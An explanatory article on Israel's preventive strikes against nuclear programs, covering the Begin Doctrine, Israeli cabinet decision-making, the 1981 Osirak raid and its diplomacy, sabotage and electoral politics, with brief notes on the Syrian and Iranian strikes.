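# Israeli preventive strikes on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear programs and their domestic politics

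## What a preventive strike is and who decides on one in Israel

Since 1981 Israel has bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, another in Syria, and enrichment plants and related facilities in Iran. In February 2026 it joined the United States in a wider war on Iran. The policy behind the attacks is called the Begin Doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the first one. Under the doctrine, Israel will not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it. Each attack also required a prime minister who wanted it, ministers who would go along and officers willing to plan it, so the policy has never worked automatically. Between 2009 and 2012 an Israeli government debated an attack on Iran but did not order one.

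### Prevention and pre-emption

A preventive strike is an attack on an adversary that is not about to attack, meant to stop it from gaining a capability that could shift the balance of power, perhaps years later. In a pre-emptive strike, a state attacks first because it believes the adversary will attack within days or hours. The usual textbook case of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian divisions were massed in Sinai and Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack.

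Governments often describe preventive strikes as pre-emptive, and Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 shows why. The army announced a "preemptive, precise, combined offensive" against the nuclear program. Its spokesman said that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon and that this, combined with Iranian leaders' repeated talk of destroying Israel, amounted to an imminent existential threat. He used "imminent" to cover both Iran's getting a bomb, which by his account was near, and an Iranian attack with it, which was an unknown length of time away.

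The motive is largely legal, because a government that called its own strike preventive would come close to admitting that it was unlawful. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, an analysis from the first days of the fighting, reports the view of the international lawyer Marko Milanovic that a state may defend itself against an attack that has begun or is imminent, but that international law has rejected a right to attack a weapons program because of what the enemy might do with it someday. The analysis agrees with Milanovic on that point and notes that the UN Security Council took the same approach to the 1981 raid.

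Just Security then offers Israel a different defense, that the June attack could count as an escalation within a war already under way. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups that Iran supports had been fighting Israel since October 2023. Patrick Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point hours after the attack began, also doubted that prevention explained it, because Israel was killing senior commanders and hitting missile production as well as nuclear sites. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Shahin Berenji, 2025) calls it a preventive war in the theorists' sense. The disagreement is partly about which targets one considers. Bombing centrifuges to stop a future weapon is prevention by any definition, whatever the reason for killing the generals.

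The label returned in 2026, when it was harder to justify. *From Iraq to Iran*, published by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, cites analysts who thought the nuclear issue fell short of the legal threshold for pre-emption. It also notes that President Donald Trump had already declared Iran's nuclear sites "obliterated" in June 2025.

### The closing window

Political scientists explain preventive war as the failure of a bargain to hold, even though war is destructive and some bargain should in principle suit both sides better. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe the promise. But both know that the rising state will have reason to break it once it is strong.

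Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight today, the stronger state expects to win 70 and its rival 30, but each would lose 20 in the fighting, leaving them with 50 and 10. Both would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45. Now suppose the rival will have a bomb in three years and could then demand 70, leaving the stronger state with 30. Under a deal, the stronger state would get 55 for three years and 30 after that. If it cares enough about the later period, it will fight now for 50, even though a lasting deal would have given it more. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, reduces the choice to a costly war today or a disadvantageous peace tomorrow.

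Inspections are the standard way to make a country's promises about its nuclear program more credible, because outsiders can check them. But inspections depend on both sides keeping to the deal. The first Trump administration left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, which gave Iran its own reason to distrust promises. Iran abandoned many of the agreement's limits in response, and Berenji traces much of its recent nuclear progress to that year.

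The "window" is the period in which an attack can still work with acceptable consequences. It may close because the target changes, as when operators fuel a reactor, or because the attacker's advantage is temporary. Temporary advantages weighed heavily in June 2025. Just Security lists the damage that Israel had done to Iranian air defenses the previous October, which Iran would eventually repair, and the weakening of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that would otherwise have led the retaliation. A 60-day limit that Trump had set for negotiations had also just run out. But another round of talks was due that weekend, which led Sullivan to doubt that Israel had reached its last resort.

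The case for a preventive strike depends on estimates of how soon the rival will have a nuclear weapon and how an attack will affect its plans. The second estimate can turn out to be wrong. Berenji argues that Iran's leaders may have come out of the June 2025 war more convinced that they need a bomb, in which case Israel fought the war and may still face the worse position it was trying to avoid.

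### Reactors and centrifuges

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, and more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot. The two main ways to make material for a bomb are therefore to turn uranium-238 into plutonium or to concentrate the uranium-235.

Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the core absorbs neutrons and decays over some days into plutonium-239. Technicians later remove the fuel, dissolve it behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which means raising its concentration of uranium-235. They spin uranium gas at very high speed, so that the heavier isotope drifts outward and the gas nearer the middle becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine adds little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them in series. Most power reactors run on uranium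 enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so the 60 percent enriched uranium that Iran had before the 2025 attack needed comparatively little further work to reach weapons grade.

For a bomber crew the difference is enormous. A reactor is usually one large building that takes years to replace, and destroying it shuts the plutonium route until someone builds another. It also sets a deadline, because bombing a reactor after it has run can scatter radioactive material. BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a comparison from an Israeli think tank, describes the Iraqi and Syrian reactors as close to completion and not yet fueled when Israel struck. Eight F-16s with F-15 escorts were enough for Iraq. (Whether Iraq's reactor could have served a weapons program is a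 separate argument.)

Centrifuges don't need a building like that. Iran had put much of its program deep underground and scattered it across the country, and its engineers knew how to make more machines. Israel sent about 200 aircraft in its first wave in June 2025, and American forces joined the twelve-day campaign. Even so, early intelligence reports that Berenji cites estimated the delay at between several months and a few years, and Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was unaccounted for. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made it harder for Israel to judge when it might want to attack again. Ministers who approve an attack on centrifuges may therefore be approving the first of several wars, rather than a single night's raid as with a reactor.

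Israel has nuclear weapons but neither confirms nor denies it, a policy known as deliberate ambiguity. It is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, as Sullivan writes for the Modern War Institute, and its preventive strikes protect this monopoly as well as Israeli cities.

### Who can propose, delay or block a strike

Formally, the decision to take Israel to war belongs to the full cabinet, which may leave it to the Security Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that decides on military operations. The prime minister ranks first among the ministers but, according to Lawfare, has no special vote.

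In practice, the prime minister has the most control over whether the Security Cabinet considers a proposed strike. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Before the Next Round*, the cabinet meets when the prime minister calls it, and the prime minister and the National Security Council, an advisory staff in the prime minister's office, determine what its members may read. Mossad, the foreign intelligence and covert operations service, answers directly to the prime minister. A prime minister can therefore start planning early, choose when to hold a vote, and block a proposal by never raising it.

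Coalition politics weakens the Security Cabinet's role in these decisions. No party has ever won a majority of the Knesset's 120 seats at an election, so every prime minister governs with partners who can leave. *Israel's War Cabinet* (Cohen and Shany, 2023) describes how party leaders demand places in the Security Cabinet whatever they know about security, and how Benjamin Netanyahu in particular came to resent having them there. He usually brought the launch of a major operation to the committee, as in Gaza in 2012 and 2014, and then ran the operation with his defense minister. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute, he has more than once approved actions that could have set off a regional war, without convening the Security Cabinet.

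War can also strengthen a weak coalition. Four days after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Benny Gantz's opposition party joined Netanyahu's government on the condition that it form a small war cabinet. Israeli politicians remember such cases when a prime minister who is short of votes begins to talk about Iran.

The defense minister runs the army day to day on the cabinet's behalf. A prime minister and defense minister who agree can decide a great deal on their own. Cohen and Shany cite August 2022, when Yair Lapid and Benny Gantz made all the political decisions in a short Gaza operation. A defense minister who disagrees can delay preparations and take the disagreement to the other ministers.

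Those ministers have the votes to block a strike, but they can find it hard to assess the case for one. The full cabinet sometimes has more than 30 members and is known for leaks, so prime ministers since Golda Meir in the 1970s have settled sensitive matters in smaller groups. Even the Security Cabinet can be unwieldy. It had fourteen members and five observers when Kremnitzer and Tsur wrote *A Preemptive Strike on Iran* during an earlier debate over Iran. They wanted ministers to hear organized presentations from the professional services and an independent analysis from the National Security Council, whose influence they judged to be limited. Without that information, a minister who doubts that time to strike is running out has little basis for challenging an officer who says it is.

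This gives the service chiefs influence, though none of them has a vote. They are the military chief of staff and the heads of Mossad, Military Intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Military Intelligence produces the main national threat assessment, so it strongly influences when the chance to strike appears to be running out. The chief of staff tells ministers whether a plan will work and what harm may follow. The chiefs also usually propose the operation. Before Israel killed an Islamic Jihad commander in Gaza in 2019, the chief of staff and the head of Shin Bet recommended the operation, the Security Cabinet approved it and the prime minister authorized it, according to the official statement in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Who is Authorized to Decide on Military Actions*.

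A chief of staff who objects cannot lawfully refuse the cabinet, but he can delay action. In October 2026, days before an election, Israeli television reported that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, was resisting Netanyahu's instruction to carry out an action that might provoke Iran. Zamir reportedly asked for further discussion and signed legal authorization. The Times of Israel's *PM, Mossad chief planned Iran op just before Israeli election* relays a later television report that Netanyahu and the head of Mossad had planned an operation without the backing of other senior security officials. If true, the later report shows how a prime minister might bypass the army. The sources for both reports were anonymous. Netanyahu called the first "nonsense", and his office denied the second.

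The United States also has, in effect, a veto over strikes on Iran, because Iran fires missiles back and Israel wants American help in stopping them. Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated after losing its reactor. Magdy and Madhani (2026) report in *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week*, citing unnamed regional officials, that in late November 2026 Netanyahu offered to have Israel strike alone if the United States would help defend it afterward. The Trump administration discouraged him, and he held off.

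### The episodes

- **7 June 1981:** Israeli aircraft destroy Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, three weeks before an Israeli election.
- **6 September 2007:** Israeli aircraft destroy Al-Kibar, an undeclared reactor in eastern Syria. Israel does not admit it at the time.
- **2009 to 2012:** Netanyahu and his defense minister, Ehud Barak, press for an attack on Iran. The government never orders it.
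- **13 June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, beginning a twelve-day war that the United States joins.
- **28 February 2026:** Israel and the United States begin a joint war on Iran.
- **Autumn 2026:** Netanyahu reportedly seeks another strike on Iran, both before the election of 27 October and after it, when his coalition has lost its majority. As of early December he has not ordered one.

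## From sabotage to a cabinet vote against Iraq's reactor, 1962 to 1981

Israel's first campaign against an enemy's weapons program relied on letter bombs and threats, and the head of Mossad lost his job over it. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets that President Gamal Abdel Nasser said could hit any target south of Beirut. German engineers, some of whom had worked on Nazi Germany's rocket program, had designed them. In Operation Damocles, Mossad, led by Isser Harel, set out to frighten the Germans into going home and to kill some of those who stayed. Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the project, disappeared in Munich that September. In November a letter bomb maimed rocket engineer Wolfgang Pilz's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. The following February a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist, and missed.

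The operation ended for political reasons. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested a Mossad agent and an Austrian accomplice for threatening the daughter of another engineer. West Germany was secretly supplying Israel with arms, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion did not want to lose them over rockets that Military Intelligence considered much less of a threat than Harel did. Harel resigned that month, and the quarrel contributed to Ben-Gurion's own resignation in June. The engineers went home over the next few years, many to jobs that West German officials helped arrange. When ministers debated Iraq in 1980, they again had to ask whether the danger was as near as those warning most loudly about it believed, and whether Israel could risk angering the country that supplied its arms.

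### Seven years of diplomacy

In 1974 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's second most powerful leader, asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, for a reactor. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2004), a thesis by a US Air Force officer, bases its account of Israel's response largely on *First Strike* (1987), by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon. Begin's close aides reviewed Nakdimon's manuscript, according to *1981 / 2012; Begin / Netanyahu* (2012), a newspaper report reposted by Begin Center Diary. The book's account of Begin is therefore well informed and perhaps biased in his favor.

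Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite power reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. France declined and instead sold it Osirak, a large research reactor, with fuel enriched to about 93 percent. Israel therefore feared both that Iraq would divert the fuel itself into a bomb and that it would use the reactor to make plutonium. (Whether Saddam intended either is a separate dispute.)

Yitzhak Rabin's government protested in Paris in April 1975, while the agreement was still a draft. France had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its leaders promised to behave as though it had. Rabin also asked the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to obstruct the sale, and Kissinger later said he had tried. In February 1977 Israel turned to Iran, still a friendly monarchy. Ford writes that an Iranian official refused to help raise the alarm because it would have drawn attention to Iran's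 plans to do the same.

After Begin took office in 1977, Israel made France a more practical offer, under which Iraq could keep its reactor if France supplied Caramel, a fuel with too little uranium-235 for a bomb. The Carter administration wanted the same change. The French foreign minister answered that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had bought something else. France also had a commercial reason to refuse, because Iraq was by far its largest customer for arms and paid mostly in oil, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, which draws on essays by Begin's ministers and generals. Italy, which was selling Iraq laboratories for handling nuclear material, was no more helpful.

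The best record of Begin's appeals to Washington is Lewis (1981), *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a cable that the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, sent two days after the raid. On 17 July 1980 Begin, at home after ten days in the hospital, spent an entire meeting with Lewis on Iraq and asked President Jimmy Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium. Lewis warned Washington to expect some unilateral Israeli action within six months, possibly an airstrike. In August Lewis brought Begin a reassuring reply, but Begin told him that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

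The two men last discussed the matter on 17 December. Lewis said that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq meant to build a weapon, but that the program went beyond Iraq's apparent needs and seemed designed to give it the option of building one. American and Israeli experts agreed on Iraq's progress and differed only slightly on when it could explode a device. Lewis also passed on a warning that hasty action would badly set back the prospects for peace in the region.

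Lewis urged Washington to brief Begin every two or three months. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, nobody did, and the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed Lewis's reports. The paper suggests that Begin took the silence for consent. That is a guess, although Lewis himself thought the lapse might have contributed to the decision. In *First word when Armageddon loomed*, written a quarter of a century later, Avner, a diplomat on Begin's staff, recalls Begin telling Lewis on the night of the raid that he had warned him repeatedly over the past months. Lewis, writing within two days of that call, was clear that Begin had not pressed the subject since December.

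### The sabotage at La Seyne and the killing in Paris

In early April 1979, days before French shippers were due to send Osirak's core to Iraq, intruders blew it up at a plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon. A previously unknown "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, and the police never caught the bombers. Time's *Attack*, an account of the 1981 raid and what led to it, puts the delay at two years and reports that the French suspected Mossad.

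In June 1980 someone beat Yahya al-Meshad to death in his room at the Méridien hotel in Paris. He was an Egyptian scientist with a senior position in the Iraqi program, and he had come to oversee the first shipment of fuel. The only known witness, a prostitute named Marie-Claude Magal, died less than a month later, and Ford writes that she was also murdered. The police arrested no one for killing al-Meshad. Time reports that the French again suspected Mossad, but Ford writes that the foreign press blamed Mossad at once and the French authorities were unconvinced.

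That August, three bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian company making Iraq's laboratories, and scientists connected with the project received threatening letters signed by a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution". Ford lists all these incidents as covert Israeli actions but cautions that Israel may have had no part in some of them. Begin Center Diary (2013) instead states as fact that Begin launched the sabotage in 1979 after his cabinet decided that diplomacy had been exhausted. That account fits poorly with the fact that Israel's foreign ministers kept lobbying Paris until the end of 1980. Mossad remains the most likely culprit because it had a motive and had used similar methods against the Germans in Egypt, but the public evidence against it is circumstantial.

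The same Begin Center Diary post reports that an intelligence committee concluded in January 1981 that sabotage was no longer enough to delay the program, and it presents this finding as the cause of the decision to bomb. But the cabinet had already approved a strike in principle in October 1980, so the finding cannot explain why ministers agreed to attack, though it may have affected the timing.

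### How the cabinet came to vote

Begin was considering a strike well before he asked ministers to vote on one. His government discussed the Iraqi program in August 1978, according to a Hebrew history of the operation published by IAFE, an aviation site. Begin asked Aharon Yariv, a former head of Military Intelligence, to assess it. Yariv had no doubt that Iraq wanted a nuclear capability, but warned that bombing the reactor once it held fuel could cause about 150,000 casualties. That year the defense minister, Ezer Weizman, told the air force commander, David Ivry, to plan an attack. Begin later put the deputy head of Mossad in charge of a team looking at ways to deal with the threat. The air force had therefore probably begun planning before the explosion at La Seyne.

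Two changes in 1980 made a strike easier to approve. Ivry's first plan required 18 to 24 aircraft, many of them for refueling, to bring four bombers to the target. In July Israel received its first F-16s, which the United States had built for Iran and which could make the trip without tankers. The defense ministry also changed hands in May, when Weizman resigned and Begin took it over himself. Weizman had ordered the plan but came to oppose the raid. Ford points out that with Begin as both prime minister and defense minister, the cabinet heard less dissent.

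Iraq invaded Iran in September, and on the 30th two Iranian jets bombed Osirak. They did little damage but scared away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis became convinced that Israel had planned its own strike for about then and called it off when Iran struck first. If so, the air force had planned the strike while ministers were still arguing. At a cabinet meeting on 14 October, according to Ford, Begin favored military action but wanted more talks with the French and the Americans. Soon afterward his ambassador in Washington reported that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and asked for a decision in principle to destroy the reactor, which most members of a smaller ministerial team had already recommended. The cabinet agreed at the end of October, on the 29th according to IAFE.

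### The case against bombing

The best-known opponents of the raid in the government were Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister and a former military chief of staff; Yosef Burg, the interior minister; and Zevulun Hammer, the education minister. Burg and Hammer belonged to the National Religious Party, whose votes Begin needed to stay in office. Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Mossad, and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Military Intelligence, also opposed it. When the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, invited the officers of the General Staff and Intelligence to speak freely, they were evenly divided, according to Jewish Virtual Library.

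Time reports that the three ministers worried most about relations with the United States. Israel would attack with American aircraft, and Military Intelligence warned the cabinet in a paper that Washington might respond with an arms embargo. Moshe Nissim, the justice minister and a supporter of the raid, later listed other objections from the debate: Iraq would treat the bombing as an act of war, Arab states would unite behind Iraq and rearm, an enemy might bomb Israel's own reactor at Dimona, and Egypt might abandon its 1979 peace treaty with Israel, the first that any Arab state had signed.

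Mark Regev, a former adviser to the prime minister, adds further doubts in The Jerusalem Post. The mission might fail, and aircrew would be flying very deep into hostile territory. Even if they succeeded, Iraq could build another reactor and protect it better. This last objection was the hardest to answer, because even someone who shared all of Begin's beliefs about Saddam could conclude that a raid would gain Israel only a little time.

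The evidence about Iraq's progress was poor enough to support either side. Some estimates put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away and others a year or two. According to Time, the autumn meetings were prompted partly by a report that Iraq might start making two or three small weapons within a year. Those who did not see Osirak as an imminent threat preferred what the Arms Control Association calls watchful waiting. Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an extract published by History News Network, claims that every intelligence indicator Begin received left time for other methods, which is too strong if he received the one-year estimate. Israel knew even less about the likely results of an attack. O'Sullivan reports in *IAF intelligence Iran beefing up air defenses* that a later Israeli air force study found the government had no clear picture in 1981 of what a strike would do to Iraq's program.

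On the day of the raid, Begin was reading a Mossad profile that, in Avner's account, described Saddam as a cruel megalomaniac who was ready to use a nuclear weapon even if he expected retaliation. Hofi, Mossad's chief, could accept all of this and still oppose a raid because he thought it was premature or would backfire.

### Begin's answers

Begin did not deny that a strike would have consequences for Israel. According to Nissim, the prospect of an atomic bomb in the hands of a ruler who would not hesitate to use it persuaded him that an embargo or a United Nations condemnation would be bearable by comparison. He also spoke to his ministers about the Holocaust. To those who preferred diplomacy, he could point out that France had refused Israel's requests for five years and that an American president had failed to change its position. In April 1981 the new secretary of state, Alexander Haig,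 confirmed on a visit to Israel that Washington had been unable to stop the French or the Italians.

Begin's more specific argument against waiting was the danger of bombing a reactor that already held fuel. *Bullseye Iraq* (McKinnon 1988) describes a press conference after the raid at which Begin said that radioactivity from a fueled reactor would have hurt hundreds of thousands of people in Baghdad, and that he would never have proposed an attack under those conditions. On this view, a minister who voted to wait for better intelligence was in effect voting never to strike. The argument won over Yadin, who changed his mind when the cabinet learned that France was about to ship 90 kilograms of enriched fuel rods. Lewis deplored the raid's timing, but he also found it credible that Israel had little time to strike, if one accepted Begin's premise that a nuclear-capable Iraq would be an unacceptable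 risk within one to three years.

The case for the deadline was weaker than it looked, however. The physicist Richard Wilson inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982 and rejected the claim that bombing it in operation would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Yariv's estimate of 150,000 casualties, in circulation since 1978, seems to have hurried the decision more than any estimate of when Iraq would have a bomb.

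Begin answered the objection that Iraq would rebuild by saying that rebuilding would take many years and that Israel would destroy the next reactor too. He thereby committed later governments to more such decisions. Even Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister and among the raid's strongest advocates, called the decision to attack perhaps the most difficult that any Israeli government had faced (quoted in *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, 1995).

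### One holdout or half the speakers

Accounts of the vote conflict, apparently because ministers voted more than once. Ivry recalled that the Security Cabinet approved the mission, then the full cabinet did, and that detailed briefings came after approval in principle. The tally usually given for the full cabinet's decision in October 1980 is ten to six. Nissim remembered that about half of those who spoke were opposed, which fits that vote well if several of Begin's supporters did not speak.

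The newspaper report in Begin Center Diary's 2012 post says there was "just one holdout" but gives no date for the vote. This cannot be the October cabinet vote if the ten-to-six count is right, and it doesn't fit the smaller ministerial committee that autumn, where Time names three opponents. The report most likely describes a later vote, in the winter or spring of 1981, after the detailed briefings and after Yadin changed his mind. If so, Begin won over nearly all the dissenting ministers within about six months. He never won over Hofi, whom the same report describes as still opposed.

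The ministers signed secrecy pledges and let Begin, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and the top generals decide the timing. Shamir and Eitan both wanted the raid, so the date was largely up to people who already supported it. Begin did not tell the Knesset or its defense committee because he expected members to leak the plan.

### Postponements and Peres's letter

The planners set five dates, according to Time. They dropped the first, in November 1980, because of the fighting between Iran and Iraq. The foreign technicians had left, and Iraq could not start the reactor without them, so a strike became less urgent until they returned early in 1981. The planners wanted a Sunday, when they expected the French to be off work, and they avoided days when Begin was due to meet Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. They eventually settled on 10 May.

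Some of the pilots were already in their cockpits that day when Begin called the operation off. He had received a handwritten letter, marked top secret, from Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party. Begin had told Peres about the plan in late December but had not asked for his opinion. In the English text of the letter that Avner published, Peres advises Begin "to desist from this thing". He argues that the deadlines in the Israeli estimates are not realistic and that "materials can be changed for other materials", probably a guarded reference to replacing the weapons-grade fuel with something like Caramel. He warns that an attack meant to prevent a disaster might cause one, and would leave Israel as isolated as a tree in the desert. He adds that others share his view.

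After the raid Peres said that he had objected only to the date, which was the day of the French presidential election, and he and Begin fought over this in the campaign. According to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*, a news report from that week, Peres also wrote in the letter that bombing a French-built reactor on election day would be grossly insensitive, and that the Socialist candidate, François Mitterrand, had agreed to restrict French nuclear activities and deserved a chance to do so. Neither point appears in Avner's text. Peres had written partly in coded phrases, so he may have been explaining afterward what he had meant. But only a closing remark about "the present time" concerns timing, and the rest is an argument against bombing the reactor at all.

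Peres had written his letter on the day the attack was scheduled, which alarmed Begin. According to IAFE, Begin concluded that someone had told Peres the schedule. If Peres had learned of it, Iraq might have too. The letter therefore delayed the raid by four weeks, but it did not change Begin's mind about the raid.

Mitterrand won, as Peres had hoped. On 26 May his foreign minister declared that France would honor all the agreements its previous government had signed, which made it harder to argue for giving Paris more time. Begin met Sadat on 4 June, and squadron commanders learned the same day that the operation was close. On Sunday 7 June Begin summoned his ministers to his home in Jerusalem for 5 p.m. They had approved the operation months earlier, although Avner recalls that most of them knew nothing of it. They did not know that the aircraft had already taken off.

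## The June 1981 raid, the election and the Begin Doctrine

The first aircraft left Etzion air base in Sinai at 4:40 p.m., by Time's account, twenty minutes before the ministers were due at Begin's home. Eight F-16s each carried two one-ton bombs, and six F-15s escorted them. The round trip of about 1,300 miles was close to the F-16's limit without aerial refueling, so ground crews topped off the tanks on the runway just before takeoff, according to the Center for Israel Education. King Hussein of Jordan, on vacation at Aqaba, saw the formation pass and tried to warn Baghdad, but the message never got through. The bombing took one minute and twenty seconds, according to Jewish Virtual Library, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. All the Israeli aircraft returned.

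Israeli officials at first meant to say little. *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981), a State Department situation report from the morning after the raid, records the deputy defense minister telling an American diplomat that Israel would wait for questions and then play the attack down, but that Begin would issue a statement if Iraq announced it. Begin's spokesman already had a text and had waited all Sunday evening for permission to release it. After Amman Radio reported a joint Israeli and Iranian raid on Monday, the government published its own version without waiting for an Iraqi announcement. Time reports that journalists at Israel Radio refused to believe it for an hour, until a colleague who was Begin's nephew checked with the prime minister.

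### What Begin promised

The government's statement, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), mostly defends the timing of the raid. Ministers had learned that Iraq would start the reactor in early July or early September, after which the danger of fallout would rule out an attack. The doctrine appears near the end, where the government says that under no circumstances would Israel "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people", and that it would defend its citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal."

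Begin expanded on this at a press conference on 9 June. According to Time, he called the raid a "morally supreme act of national self-defense". JTA reported that he said Israel would destroy nuclear installations in any Arab country if it decided that they could produce weapons to attack Israel. When a reporter asked about Libya, he joked that Israel would deal with one lunatic, Saddam Hussein, first and with the other, Muammar Gaddafi, another time. On 15 June he told American television viewers that the attack would be a precedent for every future Israeli government, and that every future prime minister would act the same way "in similar circumstances".

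Begin could not bind later cabinets, which would have to approve any new strike themselves, and the words "in similar circumstances" left his successors to decide what counted as similar. But he made inaction more embarrassing, because a prime minister who let an enemy build a bomb after June 1981 would have to explain why he had broken a public promise.

Begin also did not define an enemy or say how far a program had to go before it counted as developing a weapon, and "all the means" covers diplomacy and sabotage as well as bombing. Read literally, his promise applied to chemical weapons too, but Israel did not bomb Iraq's chemical weapons factories when Iraq made and used those weapons in the 1980s.

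The doctrine also had an exception, because according to the same statement, "no government of Israel could contemplate bombing the reactor" once it was running. In practice, this required a prime minister to act early, while the evidence about the enemy's intentions was still thin.

Later writers have made the Begin Doctrine both narrower and more ambitious. In The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, Mark Regev restates it as a refusal to let an avowed enemy develop nuclear weapons, and he treats the 2007 attack on Syria as a reassertion of it. He also concludes that even a temporary halt is worthwhile, because other events may intervene. Begin would probably have agreed, since he had promised to bomb any replacement for Osirak too. But he was talking about reactors, and his successors extended the promise to Iran's centrifuges.

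Some of Begin's evidence was wrong. His government claimed that Saddam had openly named Israel as the target, and Begin read out a supporting passage from a Baghdad newspaper. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had the article checked. In a letter of 19 June, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she wrote that the Iraqis had been describing Israel's fears rather than their own aims, and that Saddam did not appear to have made any such statement. On the Wednesday after the raid, Begin announced that the bombs had also destroyed a secret weapons room 132 feet underground, but the next day he changed the depth to 13.2 feet. The reactor's French designers and the International Atomic Energy Agency denied that the room existed, and Time suggests that he had misunderstood a chamber for neutron experiments. The government's claim that no foreign experts were hurt was also false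 if the dead Frenchman worked at the site. These mistakes show how much the public must trust one politician's reading of secret intelligence under the doctrine, though they don't settle whether the reactor was dangerous.

### Whether the election set the date

Within a day, Labor accused Begin of timing the raid for the election on 30 June. Mordechai Gur, a former military chief of staff who spoke for the party on the issue, made the most specific case. He told reporters that the reactor was further from completion than Begin had suggested and that the attack could have waited until after the vote, because even if Begin's Likud party lost, his government would stay on as a caretaker for several months until the Knesset approved a new one. Gur was right about the procedure, since even after Begin won, his new government did not take office until August.

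Whether Begin could safely wait until after the election depended on when Iraq would start the reactor. A September start would have left him two months after the vote, and a start in the first week of July would have left him a few days. According to Time, his office received two more reports in late May that pointed to July. By then the plan was also leaking. On 22 May Ezer Weizman, the former defense minister, told a Labor member of the Knesset about it.

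The dates that Israel set and dropped are the best evidence that the raid was not timed for the campaign. The first was in November 1980, when the next election was still a year away. Begin moved the election up to June only after his finance minister, Yigal Hurwitz, resigned in January (National Library of Israel). Begin then canceled an attack in February because his deputy, Yigael Yadin, objected, another in March for unknown reasons, and the one on 10 May after Peres's letter. If the air force had attacked on any of the first three dates, the raid would have come more than three months before the vote. Ambassador Lewis also wrote in a cable on 9 June that his talks with Begin in 1980 had left him in no doubt that Israel would destroy the reactor before it began operating (National Security Archive, 1981).

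Begin always denied an electoral motive. He said he would never have put pilots in danger for his party's sake, and Regev adds that a failed mission could have hurt him at the polls. But Begin admitted that the election affected the date. He feared that Peres would win and shelve the plan, so he wanted the raid over before polling day. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* gives the same explanation.

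This is less cynical than bombing for votes, but it should still trouble anyone who believes in democracy. Begin believed that voters might be about to choose a government that would not attack, and he acted while he could still decide. The explanation fits January, when Labor was heading for a landslide, better than June, because the parties were roughly level by the end of May. It also doesn't fully answer Gur, because Begin could legally have bombed the reactor in July after losing, though he would have had very little authority to do so when the incoming prime minister had opposed the raid in writing.

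The election probably brought the raid forward by a few weeks at most. It cannot explain the decision itself, which the cabinet had made the previous October.

### The polls and the price of a color television

Begin had regained most of his popularity before the raid. Time reports that Likud trailed Labor by 14 percent to 44 percent in January but led by 38 to 33 in a poll taken before the attack. The Israel Democracy Institute's *About the 1981 Elections* nevertheless credits the successful attack with restoring his popularity.

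The main rival explanation is the economic policy of Yoram Aridor, who became finance minister in January 1981 and abandoned his predecessor's austerity. Before the election, according to the CIA's intelligence assessment *Israel* (1982), he cut the purchase tax on cars, cameras and color televisions, eased income tax for the middle class, and raised subsidies on bread, dairy products, meat, fuel and public transportation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's election campaign* (1981) reports that the price of a color television fell by nearly a third and that importers flew in extra planeloads of sets from West Germany.

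The Bank of Israel's *Government and Nongovernment Public Sector* puts subsidies at 3 billion shekels in 1980 and 17.5 billion in 1981. Prices roughly doubled over the same period, but subsidies still more than doubled as a share of national output, to 7.4 percent. The treasury had budgeted 6 billion shekels for subsidies on basic goods and services in the fiscal year but allocated 16 billion. The cuts in purchase tax and other indirect taxes cost another 2 percent or so of national output.

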